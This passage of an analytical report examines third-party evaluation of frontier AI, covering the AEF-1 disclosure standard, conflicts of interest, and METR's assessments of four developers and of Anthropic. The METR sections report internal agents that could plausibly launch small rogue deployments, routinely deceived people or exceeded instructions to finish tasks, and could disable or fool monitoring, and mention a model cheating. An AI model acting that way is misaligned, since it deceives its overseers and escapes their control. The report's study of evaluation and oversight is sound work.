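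SecureBio takes other precautions with the tasks outside the holdout set. It does not give companies the solutions or scoring information for its private tests. It reports only summary statistics, since a developer that learned which questions its model had failed could train it on those topics and improve the score without making the model any safer. It also adds "canary strings", distinctive character sequences that let people spot a test in public text or training data. Contracts forbid companies to train on any part of the tests, and SecureBio says its procedures protect against harmful misuse even if a company breaks the contract.

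SecureBio withholds material that appears in the existing BioTIER refusal set or that people it consults in universities, civil society and governments consider hazardous. Relying on an outside list and outside advice is better than leaving the decision to the evaluator alone or to the developer, which might call an embarrassing result dangerous.

Readers can't check a test whose questions are private. SecureBio has promised to state which of its tests are private, shared with collaborators or public. It could also let another evaluator inspect the private ones, so that someone without a stake in the result could confirm that the questions measure what SecureBio thinks they do.

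Government testers have not settled how much to disclose either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It dropped "safety" from its name when it shifted its focus to the science of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI, this was the network's first document on best practice and was completed in time for a meeting in Seoul. In an account of a separate network discussion, UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and making dangerous abilities harder to reproduce, and calls what to share "an open question". Participants thought the tension would matter less for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure.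 They also thought report templates could be useful, but asked how flexible they should be, given how much evaluations vary.

AEF-1 avoids that difficulty. The facts evaluators disclose under it, such as who paid, who controlled the write-up and how much access they had, can fit on the same form whether the test concerns pathogens or malware.

### How it compares with developers' practice and with auditing

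Four months before AEF-1, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published an account of how its member companies use outside assessments. The Forum lists three purposes: confirmation of safety claims, robustness (adding an independent method), and supplementation (bringing in expertise the company lacks).

AEF-1's conditions matter much more for some of these purposes than for others. A company that hires a virologist because it employs none needs good advice, and it doesn't matter much if the virologist is on its payroll and never publishes. When the purpose is robustness, the outsider must choose the method, but the results could stay private. Confirmation needs all of AEF-1's conditions, because the company is asking other people to believe something on the outsider's word. The industry body recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company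 to decide when its claims need confirming.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets a higher standard than either document. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

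These assurance levels indicate how much confidence an assessment can support, which AEF-1 leaves open. AEF-1 helps readers decide whether to believe the evaluators, but an evaluator could satisfy it with three days and a chat window, provided that it was independent, described its access honestly and admitted that the access was insufficient. The report would be trustworthy but would prove very little. A system card that cited an outside test would ideally state both its assurance level and whether it met AEF-1. Conrad Stosz, AEF-1's first-named author, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two proposals' agreement on the value of deep access is not independent support for it.

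### The September 2026 letter

AEF-1 describes how evaluators should conduct themselves. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for outsiders to work inside their firms, the network published an open letter about what companies should do in return. The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and several heads of evaluation organisations.

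The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators, and to let them examine training, deployment, safeguards and serious incidents as well as models. It sets minimum conditions in five areas:

- **Independence.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
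- **Differing views.** Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the work. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they reach unflattering conclusions.
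- **Access.** Evaluators should be able to use the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and to talk to employees one on one.

The condition on transparency allows redaction, but only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit is a useful addition to the redaction rights that developers and evaluators had discussed before. Much of what a company needs to hide at launch is harmless to publish a year later, and with a deadline the evaluator does not have to argue for disclosure a second time. Intellectual property is still a broad exception, though, and the letter names no one to settle disputes over what that exception covers.

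Letting evaluators publish their disagreements would also help readers. If three teams examine a model and one is worried, a joint report may reduce the worry to a cautious sentence.

The condition on retaliation is the hardest to put into practice. The letter includes a request for secure funding but does not specify who would provide it. A developer that provides the funding can retaliate by letting the contract lapse, and if the money comes from donors instead, readers will want to know about them.

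The signatories consider their list incomplete and want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced", with AEF-1 as one example. They also think embedded evaluators should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them. This matters because a company could use one group of trusted insiders to justify keeping everyone else out.

### The case that evaluators are not independent

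The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) responded sharply to the letter's demand for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he argues that the network's members are themselves too closely tied to the industry, because wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluation groups, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that checked on those companies. He accepts some exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

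He says his argument is about the structure of the field and how much the public can trust it, not individuals' motives. He expects supporters to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Neither reply would change the pattern he describes.

The pattern is real, but it doesn't show whether these ties push evaluators toward reassurance or alarm. Investors in AI companies would gain from reassuring reports. But critics of effective altruism often complain that its followers exaggerate the dangers, and Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". Evaluators with these ties have also published findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed, such as METR's on how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. This is evidence that the evaluators haven't simply been captured, but it doesn't answer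 the complaint about legitimacy, because readers can't see which findings an evaluator softened or chose not to pursue.

Some people involved in the network responded to the post by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and that about a third of them are self-citations. He contrasts its 19 pages with the one-page policy that medical journal editors use. The comparison of length is unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redaction, but the standard's details do reflect its failure to borrow from medicine.

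#### Recent jobs and job offers

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. The truthful answer can be no even if a staff member resigned from the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or is negotiating a job there. Academic journals' disclosure rules cover a longer period; PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

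Bak-Coleman gives examples from published work. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI, which lists them as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. A METR staff member who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report covering the company, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

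The standard's general rule, in section 2.4, is broader than its checklist and should require disclosure of a pending job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. METR did report the job talks in its notes on the process, which is how Bak-Coleman knows of them. His claim that such an evaluator would "still be considered independent" therefore goes a little too far. But people fill in checklists by answering the listed questions, and the other two examples suggest that the general rule does not reliably get conflicts disclosed when the specific question omits them.

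AEF-1 could fix this with one more question, on whether anyone on the team has worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer or a direct competitor in the past four years. Answering yes should not disqualify evaluators, because many would have to, and former employees can be valuable because they know a company's weaknesses. Publishing job talks might reveal that a particular person plans to leave, so the evaluator could report them without a name or take that person off the assessment.

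#### Competitors' stakes

Section 2.2 rules out control by the company under test, but not by its rivals. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, the evaluator would still meet that condition. However, section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose any shares that OpenAI held.

The criticism is correct on the text, since section 2.2 omits rivals. A rival that controls an evaluator might want an alarming report or access to the secrets the evaluator can see. It might even prefer a reassuring report, if both companies hoped to avoid regulation. AEF-1's employment question mentions rivals, so their absence from section 2.2 appears to be an oversight. In practice, the gap is less dangerous than it looks, because the developer under test has strong reason to turn away an evaluator that its rival controls.

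A minority stake is a more likely problem than outright control. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. American heart associations have a workable rule for such conflicts. A guideline panel member with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly keep anyone with a financial interest in a rival of the company being assessed from deciding on the final conclusions. The September letter already closes part of the gap for embedded evaluators by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

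#### Family and donors

To show how conflicts of interest can go undetected, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. The two founders had asked the father to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

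The general rule would still require an honest evaluator to disclose all of it, and a dishonest one could lie on a longer form too. The story is more useful as a warning about well-meaning evaluators who don't think of a sibling's shares as relevant. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes with approval, has a better test for them. METR asks staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. AEF-1 would be stronger if its checklist ended with that question.

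Donors' holdings are the more serious omission. Many evaluators rely on donations to avoid taking developers' money, but this protects them less if the donors own shares in developers. A grant that arrives in advance and doesn't depend on results puts less pressure on an evaluator than a fee, but an evaluator that gets most of its budget from one donor will know what that donor owns. The September letter doesn't address this either. Evaluators could list any donor that provides more than, say, a tenth of their income, along with the donor's known stakes in AI companies. If they can't find out about private holdings, they could ask the donor and publish the answer or the refusal.

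#### Fear of losing access

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with developers using future access to influence present evaluations. This criticism is the hardest to address in the standard because every evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill has the same conflict. A checklist answer would be identical in every report, so readers would learn nothing from it about any particular one.

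An evaluator can't remove this pressure on its own, but a developer could reduce it by publicly promising, in advance, access to its next several models whatever the evaluator finds. The letter's call for protection against retaliation lends some support to this idea, although the protections it specifies concern lawsuits and funding. Without such a promise, someone other than the developer has to decide which evaluators get access.

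### Proposals for an outside body

Several groups have proposed giving that decision to a new institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It describes the present system as relying entirely on evaluations that companies produce and vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models, though they too have mostly depended on developers for access.

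An accrediting body could define independence without the evaluators' involvement, check their answers about jobs and shareholdings, and remove those that hid something, but a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator on the list. To prevent that, the body would have to both pay and assign the evaluators, so that an evaluator's next job depended on the quality of its last report rather than on whether the developer liked it. Developers would still need to give access to whichever evaluator was assigned, which probably requires a law.

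AI companies could fund assessments without paying their examiners directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into, modeled on Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler safety. The plan's supporters want such institutions in place before a disaster forces governments to create them. A common fund would give each company less influence over any one finding, but the companies could still press together for a smaller budget or softer rules, so it would matter a great deal who governs the fund.

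The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license independent verification organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises it for creating both oversight and a market for it. A market helps if it brings in more evaluators, but it also lets developers choose a lenient one unless the licensing rules are strict or someone else chooses the evaluator.

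People who support accreditation can have a financial interest in it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and a note with the article discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assurance services. Stricter accreditation could bring such firms more work and shut out small research groups that can't afford the paperwork, yet these groups designed many of the dangerous-capability tests that developers now cite. A clearinghouse could accommodate both the firms and the small groups by charging small organisations less and judging them on their technical work.

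The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Accreditation could make this worse, since readers may stop asking about an accredited evaluator's access and timing. Any accrediting body should therefore require a completed disclosure form with each report. AEF-1's checklist, with added questions about recent work, discussions of possible jobs and donors' holdings, would be a practical starting point.

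## METR's 2026 report on four companies

In February 2026, about ten weeks after AEF-1 was released, METR began assessing four large developers together, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR examine the most capable models they had in-house, read the models' raw reasoning and see non-public information about how staff used them. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May. It called the exercise a pilot and explained how its need for the companies' goodwill had affected the work.

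### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR studied AI agents that the four companies were already using internally. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and METR wanted to know whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A test before release, by contrast, examines what could go wrong once the public has a particular model.

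The risk from AI agents depends on the company using them as well as the model. Suppose two companies use equally capable agents. One gives them access to a few systems and checks what they do, while the other gives them broad permissions and rarely looks at the logs. A test of the model would produce the same score for both, although the second company is taking a much bigger risk.

Assessing the company also covers internal use before a release, when neither California's law nor the EU's code entitles the public to a report. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk (*Updates*). By November 2025, METR planned to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry.

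Periodic assessment frees evaluators from the rush before a launch, but a company could start using a much stronger model the day after an assessment ends, and the next one might be months away. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Company assessments also don't replace release tests. METR's assessment covered agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, so it didn't test whether a member of the public could use a model to help make a pathogen.

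### From access to publication

METR's assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and its conclusions apply to the agents in use during those four weeks. METR may not have had access to every model for the whole period. It published the report nine weeks after the window closed. That is a long delay for a report that predicted the danger would increase substantially within months, although METR needed some of the time to agree with the four companies on what it could disclose.

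METR and the four companies had to negotiate terms before the assessments could begin. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning, which METR had lacked when it tested o3. METR partly had to trust that these were the most capable models, since an outsider can't easily check whether a developer has a stronger one it hasn't mentioned. The companies also shared information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

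METR could not have obtained some of this information elsewhere. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, companies privately told METR about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. They also described how their models were built. From this, METR learned that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor reading the written reasoning would be more likely to catch a plot. METR checked part of this by measuring how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

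METR also drew on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the reasoning might read well without reflecting how the model reached its answer. METR mostly had to trust the companies on this, as it did with OpenAI's checklist answers for GPT-5.

METR then wrote the private reports, and each company decided which of its non-public information could be made public. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report, making clear that it was giving notice and not requesting approval. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

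The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement because METR had previously had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's announcement that the companies "had no editorial control". They did, however, control much of the evidence that METR could print to support its conclusions. Not all of METR's later work had the same terms. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October.

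### The main findings

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. To finish hard tasks, or appear to finish them, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, puts the number of incidents in the report at 44. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances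 of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and agents could in principle disable or fool it.

### The option to leave silently

A company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn for any reason. Because the private reports came before the approvals, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then left.

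Readers know that the four named companies stayed in the project, but not how many companies started it. xAI, for example, is not among the four, and may have declined to join, never been invited, or joined and then left. METR lists Amazon as a past partner in piloting "frontier risk assessments", but that could refer to a different project, so it isn't evidence that Amazon joined this one.

Asking METR whether a company had left would probably not settle the matter. METR explained in February 2026 that its confidentiality policy warns staff that confirming a lack of access to something "reveals information by exclusion". Similarly, if METR announced after one round of assessments that no company had left, people would conclude that one had the next time METR made no such announcement. To keep its promise that companies can leave without disclosure, METR therefore has to say nothing even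 when none of them leave.

The exit option does little to weaken METR's alarming conclusion that agents at the companies that stayed could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Another company's departure would not make that false. The option does more to weaken the reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, if readers apply it to the whole industry. Suppose five companies had joined and the one with the weakest security had left after reading its private report. The reassuring conclusion could be correct for the remaining four and wrong for the fifth, the company the public would most need to know about.

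The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe would have avoided much of this, because the public would have learned of every assessment. But METR was asking companies to join a process nobody had tried before, and some might have refused if leaving would have embarrassed them publicly. An assessment of four major developers is much more valuable than a perfectly transparent assessment of one.

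That argument is weaker for later rounds, because companies now know what the process involves. METR could publish the number of companies that sign up at the start, without their names. If six signed up and four appeared in the report, readers would know that two had left. Some companies would still object, because in such a small industry people might correctly guess which ones had left. But this is a much smaller risk for a company than a public notice of its withdrawal.

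### What the redaction statement covers

METR stated that, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because METR saw the redacted material and readers did not. The statement is more credible because METR has also disclosed when important evidence was removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

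The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR acknowledged that they removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, so the statement does not mean that they removed little. METR did not flag these removals individually. It added a note only when it considered a redaction "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, and it described that judgement as subjective. "Highly relevant" sounds like a stricter test than "important", so readers can't be sure how METR treated material that was important but not highly relevant.

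Details that matter little one at a time can also matter a lot together. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious flaw, and the company redacts ten independent details, each 1.2 times as likely to exist if the flaw is real as if it is not. Seeing one of these details would raise the reader's estimate only to about 12%. Seeing all ten would multiply the odds by 1.2 to the power of 10, or about 6.2, and raise the estimate to about 41%. If METR considered each redaction separately, it might flag none of them. METR could still take all ten details into account in its own conclusion, but readers could not use them to check that conclusion.

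The statement also covers only METR's own conclusions, which concern the risk of rogue deployments across the companies. A regulator might want to know which company has the worst monitoring, and a customer might want to know which to trust with sensitive work. Evidence could be decisive for either of them without being important to METR's overall conclusion.

A single statement about redactions for all four companies hides differences in how much each removed. One company might have allowed METR to publish nearly everything, while another might have removed every awkward detail that METR didn't consider highly relevant. METR could fix this by writing a separate statement for each company, with the number of redactions and the general subject of each redaction. This would reveal very little confidential information and give credit to companies that were more open.

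### How company relations affected the report

METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses, and it admitted that this affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so it let some pass that it might otherwise have challenged, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

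METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful author would cut such claims anyway, but METR did not address whether it was equally strict with flattering ones. If it cut weak criticism but kept weak praise, the report would make the companies look better than the evidence justified, even if METR could defend each cut. METR stands by its claims and conclusions.

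This pressure comes mainly from METR's need for access to companies' internal models, which donors can't supply. METR relies on donations for money, and it cannot accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. One reader commented under the report's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of this pilot, although a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims also has something to lose if no credible evaluator will work with it.

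METR's account is more informative about this pressure than an AEF-1 checklist could be, because it describes particular decisions. It also shows that the pressure was to soften alarming findings. Readers can therefore be fairly confident in the alarming findings that METR still published, and should be more cautious about the reassuring ones.

Disclosure does not remedy the problem, though. Readers can't tell how large the effect was because they don't know how many claims METR dropped or which redactions it would have fought if it had not needed future access. Disclosure also does not reduce the pressure on the next assessment.

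Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own conclusions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily see which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra also points out that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed safety information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents. The details that companies removed from METR's report might therefore have been useful to other developers as well as to the public.

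Publishing evidence is a good safeguard against conclusions that are too generous to a company, because readers can check them against the facts. It is a weaker safeguard against omissions, because readers can't evaluate facts they have never seen. To check for omissions, a reviewer who doesn't need the companies' goodwill would have to read the private reports alongside the public one. A government institute could do this only if its own access didn't depend on the companies volunteering it. The reviewer could then publish a short opinion on whether the omissions favoured the companies, without revealing what was omitted.

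METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. A contract could list the permitted reasons for redactions, such as security or trade secrets, and require the company to give one for each redaction. In the pilot, METR had to decide which redactions were worth contesting. Under such a contract, it would lose less goodwill when it challenged a weak reason.

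## METR's reviews of Anthropic and its work inside the company

Anthropic argues in published reports that the catastrophic risks from its models are low. METR has reviewed these arguments five times, in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. From August to October 2026, METR staff also worked at Anthropic on a separate question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. By November, METR had much deeper access and Anthropic no longer held a veto, but Anthropic removed far more of METR's evidence than before.

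### Checking Anthropic's own reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report, a draft critique by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for autonomy. Key employees answered questions in interviews. Anthropic also filled in an assurance checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5, but METR could not publish the answers.

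Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to cut from its own report. Anthropic said it was cutting text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR compared the full and redacted versions and considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements.

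METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR recommended one improvement, which was that Anthropic summarise the redacted information METR had relied on about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic did not publish the number, but it then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.

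METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that it thought Opus 4 might reason in misaligned ways "instinctively" without this being obvious in the tests.

For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The same month, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

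METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

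METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. This was the most important part of the review, and a reader told only that METR agreed would have missed it. METR published its original review together with an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original.

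Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions this time, but much of the evidence was still secret because Anthropic left it out of its report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

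METR's last two reviews covered different parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

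Sixteen days later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, along with a review of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of that report and the data METR had seen during the assessment.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Terms on publication | Redactions |
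|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage-risk review, October 2025 (METR) | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, written answers, interviews | METR commented on Anthropic's cuts but could not publish the checklist answers | Small cuts to Anthropic's report, which METR found justified |
| Automated-research review, May 2026 (METR) | The report, extra non-public material and some information from an earlier review | METR published both the original and updated reviews | None for METR to assess, though Anthropic left much of its evidence out of the report |
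| Misalignment review, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | None |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 (METR) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
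| Automated-research review, November 2026 (METR) | Private version of the report and the assessment's data | Same as for the acceleration assessment | METR described all those important to its conclusions |

The number of redactions is a misleading way to compare these documents. The October review had fewer than the November assessment, but Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely, and its reviewers had seen little beyond the report itself. METR had far more secret material to discuss in November, so Anthropic had far more to remove. A redaction statement therefore needs to appear alongside the evaluator's access and publication terms.

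### The terms from October 2026

On 14 October 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment, including what it expects to be able to tell the public. METR applied this approach to both November documents. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

The next day, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It plans to show this material to outside evaluators, who would share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

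Anthropic wants these evaluators to be experts who understand how tests can go wrong. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several others.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)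 that OpenAI has not yet done so.

For the November documents, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". This was much broader than the list of permitted redactions that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed, which did not cover findings that were merely unfavourable. Anthropic could have removed an embarrassing survey result simply because it was unpublished. METR could have disclosed that a finding depended on the missing result, but readers would not have known whether Anthropic was protecting a trade secret or its reputation.

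EconoTimes describes Anthropic's power under the October arrangement as covering "certain sensitive findings", which sounds narrower. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the contract's wording on redactions, without revealing anything about its models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's acceleration assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

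Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try those models itself. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic announced employee-like access after nine of the assessment's eleven weeks had passed, so METR may not have had that level of access throughout.

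The dates when each model became available to most employees were among the most useful records. METR could use them to place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Halfway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that says it takes safety seriously should expect people to ask how much computing power it uses for safety, and METR was right to disclose that it could not find out.

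METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It is difficult to know how much that risk influenced the report, but METR did publicly object to the effect of Anthropic's redactions.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

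Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The comparison covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

METR based part of this judgement on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The multiples in the table come from Bot Mutiny's account of the assessment. The last column multiplies each by 12 to show how many months one year of progress at the new rate would take at the old rate.

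| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |
| Other values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 | 16 or 36 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |

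The main estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Brinsa, the interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the acceleration look larger. But strong results from newer unreleased models made it more likely that the change was lasting rather than a single jump. The benchmarks are becoming less useful as models approach the maximum scores.

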